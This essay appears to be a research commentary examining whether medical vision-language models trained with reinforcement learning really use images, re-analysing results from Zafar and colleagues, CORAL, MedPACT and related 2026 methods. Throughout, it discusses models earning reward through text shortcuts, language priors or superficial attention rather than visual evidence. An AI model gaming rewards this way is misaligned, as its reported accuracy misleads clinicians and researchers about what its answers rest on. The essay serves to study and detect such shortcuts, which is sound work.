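Huang and colleagues trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on 16,512 text-only medical exam questions and another on 115,456 image questions from PMC-VQA. The model's average score across six image benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 54.9% after training on text, but only to 53.7% after training on images.

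This result prompted Zafar and colleagues to investigate whether such models use the image. Their summary of that work, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, argues that text-trained models shouldn't be competitive on a benchmark that requires looking at images. I don't think this follows, because the text-trained model could already process images before its text training and received them in the tests. Better medical reasoning could raise its score without any shortcut.

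The advantage of text training also depends on a single benchmark. On PathVQA, the text-trained model scored 66.8% and the image-trained one 57.1%. Over the other five benchmarks, the image-trained model was slightly ahead, 53.0% to 52.5%. The same is true of the 3-billion-parameter versions. Huang and colleagues blame the quality of the image questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the text of articles.

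### What the reward did to image use

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and both of these trained versions on 100 questions each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each question came with the correct image, a grey one and a random image from the same benchmark. Their two main measures are:

- The visual reliance score, which is accuracy with the correct image minus accuracy with the random one.
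- Image sensitivity, which is the share of answers that differ between the correct and the random image.

Image sensitivity was 48.2% for the original model, 50.0% for the text-trained model and 39.8% for the image-trained model. The image-trained model was the most accurate, at 58.8%, compared with about 56% for the other two. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves accuracy but makes models depend less on images.

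Their published rates let us sort the changed answers into three groups.

| Model | Right only with the correct image | Right only with the random image | Wrong both times, with different answers | All changed answers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 107 | 56 | 30 | 193 |
| Text-trained | 108 | 66 | 26 | 200 |
| Image-trained | 93 | 53 | 13 | 159 |

The image-trained model changed 34 fewer answers than the original did. Half of that drop, 17 answers, came from fewer switches between wrong answers, which isn't a loss of useful image reading. The visual reliance score, which is the first column minus the second, divided by 400, fell from 12.7 to 10.0 points. That is a difference of 11 questions, which could easily be chance.

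Even a real drop in the first column would be ambiguous. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) points out that a case can leave that column because the model now answers correctly with both images or answers wrongly with the correct image.

The results on PMC-VQA, the collection used to train the image-trained model, are better evidence of a shortcut. Training raised accuracy by 7 points with the correct images (from 50% to 57%), but by 19 points with grey images (from 29% to 48%) and with random images (from 25% to 44%). The model therefore seems to have learned regularities in the text of PMC-VQA. Its accuracy with grey images didn't improve on average on the other three benchmarks, so these regularities are probably specific to PMC-VQA.

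Two other findings in the paper are weaker than they sound. With grey images, the text-trained model kept 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy, but so did the original model, which fell from 54% to 44%. Zafar and colleagues still take the text-trained model's result as definitive evidence of a text shortcut. They also report "hallucinated visual reasoning" in 38–43% of responses, where a model described the image but gave the same answer when shown a random image instead. However, the same answer is often right for both images.

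### Did the wrong slides really help?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the text-trained model answered 56% of PathVQA questions correctly when shown the right slide and 65% when shown a random one. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as reverse dependence, meaning that the model has learned text patterns that the right slide disrupts.

With 100 questions, this gap isn't distinguishable from zero. The model changed 46 of its answers when the slides changed, for a net gain of nine correct answers. It could have gone from wrong to right on 27 questions, from right to wrong on 18, and from one wrong answer to another on one. If the random slides made no difference to accuracy, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 18 would occur about 23% of the time.

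The paper's table supports the same conclusion. It gives a visual reliance score of −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.05, and marks the score as not significant. The abstract and the online summary report the negative score without the interval. The score was also the lowest of 12, from three models on four benchmarks, and the lowest of many uncertain scores tends to be below its true value.

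The result does indicate that the right slides gave this model no clear benefit on PathVQA. The intervals for the other two models also include zero, but each extends to a benefit of more than ten points.

### Rewarding answers that change with the image

If rewarding only the answer allows shortcuts, one remedy is to reward the model for responding to the image as well. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this and called the result CORAL. For each training image, they used CLIP to find the most similar image with a different recorded answer. The reward is

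$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer is correct}] + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{answer differs for the similar image}].$$

A correct answer earns 1, or 1.5 if it changes when the image does. A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it changes, because the reward does not depend on whether the new answer is right.

The choice of image pairs may also be faulty. In these benchmarks, the recorded answer for an image might be "no" to one question and "yes" to another. Zafar and colleagues required the paired images to have different recorded answers, but they don't mention requiring the questions to match. The similarity between paired images reached 1.00 in all three source collections. Since these collections often have several questions per image, some pairs may be the same image twice, in which case the reward would encourage the model to contradict itself.

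The table shows average accuracy on the same four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each.

| Image | Original model | CORAL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56.5% | 63.3% | +6.7 |
| Grey | 43.5% | 51.0% | +7.5 |
| Shuffled | 43.8% | 46.8% | +3.0 |
| None | 34.5% | 50.8% | +16.3 |

CORAL is more accurate than the original model, although the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.75 to 12.5 points. It isn't clear that the reward for changing answers caused the gain, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without that reward, and three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training pairs. On VQA-RAD, the only benchmark that didn't supply any, CORAL gained six points, which could be due to chance.

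CORAL's dependence on the image didn't clearly increase. Replacing the correct image with a grey one lowered the original model's score by 13.0 points and CORAL's by 12.3. Removing the image lowered their scores by 22.0 and 12.5 points. Some of that larger gap may not reflect weaker reliance on the image. The original model did worse with no image than with a grey one, so it may have declined to answer more often when it had no image, while CORAL learned to give short answers every time.

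CORAL also changed fewer of its answers than the original model when the images were shuffled (30% compared with 48%), even though its reward encourages such changes. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work. However, about three quarters of CORAL's changes were from a right answer with the correct image to a wrong one with the shuffled image, compared with 55% of the original model's. CORAL therefore seems to use images less often, but when it does use them, they more often help it answer correctly.

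The meaning of "shuffled" here is uncertain. This paper describes cutting the image into small squares and rearranging them, while *Beyond Accuracy* describes replacing it with a random image from the same benchmark. Both papers report identical average accuracies for the three models they share, so one description is probably wrong. If CORAL was tested on random images, the test was similar to its training.

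Under either description, Zafar and colleagues did test CORAL on interventions it wasn't trained on, namely grey and missing images. It gained accuracy in those tests without becoming more dependent on the image.

### Rewarding a model for looking in the right place

Some 2026 methods reward the model for finding the evidence. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment for Medical Visual Question Answering*, trained a model, MedPACT, that can zoom in on part of an image before answering. For each zoom, they calculate the probability of the correct answer in three situations: after the model sees the chosen region ($U_+$), before it zooms ($U_{\text{now}}$), and after it sees a random region of the same size from the same image ($\bar{U}_c$). The credit for the zoom is

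$$C = \min\{U_+ - U_{\text{now}},\; U_+ - \bar{U}_c\}.$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% before zooming, 80% after seeing the chosen region and 60% after seeing a random one. The credit is then 0.2, because the gain over the random region (0.2) is smaller than the gain over not zooming (0.3). The random region is a control, like the rectangle that Lotfinia and colleagues placed away from the disease. A zoom can also earn credit by leading the model to a better next step, even if it doesn't determine the answer.

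Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same questions with a reward only for correct answers, a comparison that is missing for CORAL. On PathVQA, which neither copy had trained on, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% before training, 67.1% with the reward only for correct answers and 70.2% with credit for useful zooms. The zoom credit also improved accuracy on the other three benchmarks in this comparison.

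These gains don't show that the model relies on the disease. Training gives credit to any region that makes the correct answer more likely, and for a pneumothorax that could be the chest tube. MedPACT also zooms only about 0.4 to 0.5 times per question on average, so it answers at least about half of the questions without zooming. Its main results all use the original images, and testing whether the accuracy carries over to new benchmarks doesn't show what the answers depend on.

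Other methods reward the model for drawing a box in the right place on the image. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) makes this reward stricter as the model improves, because a strict standard at the start would give nearly every attempt a reward of zero and leave the model with nothing to learn from. The paper reports more accurate localisation, but since the reward trains that skill directly, this result alone doesn't show that the model relies on the boxed area when it answers.

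*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the model to draw a box around every anatomical region and describe it, and rewards both. According to the paper, this forces the model to ground its reasoning in the X-ray. But the heart and lungs are in roughly the same place on most chest X-rays, so a model can draw passable boxes by memorizing their usual positions. The reward for correct regional findings is harder to earn without using the X-ray, though a model can still guess common findings.

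*CARE* (2026) finds the relevant region with separate models and gives it to the answering model as a close-up or a mask. The answering model's reward covers correctness, format and reasoning length, so the model can earn the full reward while ignoring the close-up.

Two methods from outside medicine train models using the effect of changing the image. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) hides the marked evidence and finds the words in the response whose probabilities shift. It then rewards correct responses in which the model attends much more to the image at those words than elsewhere. Attention is an unreliable sign of what determines an answer, so a model could learn to attend to the image at those words without relying more on the evidence.

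*CPPO* (2026) trains the model's probabilities to change when information is removed from an image, but not when the image is altered with the information preserved. This resembles the paired tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, where an answer should change only when the label does. A medical version would need a new kind of test, such as an opposite-label swap, because the model would already have been trained on altered images.

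### Choosing questions that need the image

Researchers can also change the training questions instead of the reward. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), another study from outside medicine, describes a training set built so that the answers depend on the images. To check this, before training on the set, the researchers had a model answer each question 16 times with its image and 16 times without. Only 0.3% of the model's answers without images were correct.

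This matters because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of right and wrong responses. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that a group of five answers includes both right and wrong ones is about 1.5% when $p$ is 0.3%, so a model that ignores the image almost never receives a useful signal. The chance rises to 94% for a yes-or-no question that the model answers by guessing. Over many questions, the rewards for lucky guesses cancel out if the wording gives no clue to the answer, but if it favours one answer even slightly, they add up and the model learns the language prior.

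Many medical questions have only two possible answers, so the success rate without images can't get close to zero. Training could instead ask the same question about two X-rays with opposite labels and reward the model only if it gets both right. A model that gives the same answer to both would never get the reward, and one that guesses at random would get it a quarter of the time.

Such pairs would still reward a model for finding the chest tube if only the patient with the pneumothorax has one. So the pairs would also have to match on tubes, with either both patients or neither having one. Researchers could then test the model by hiding the edge of the collapsed lung, a change it would not have seen in training.
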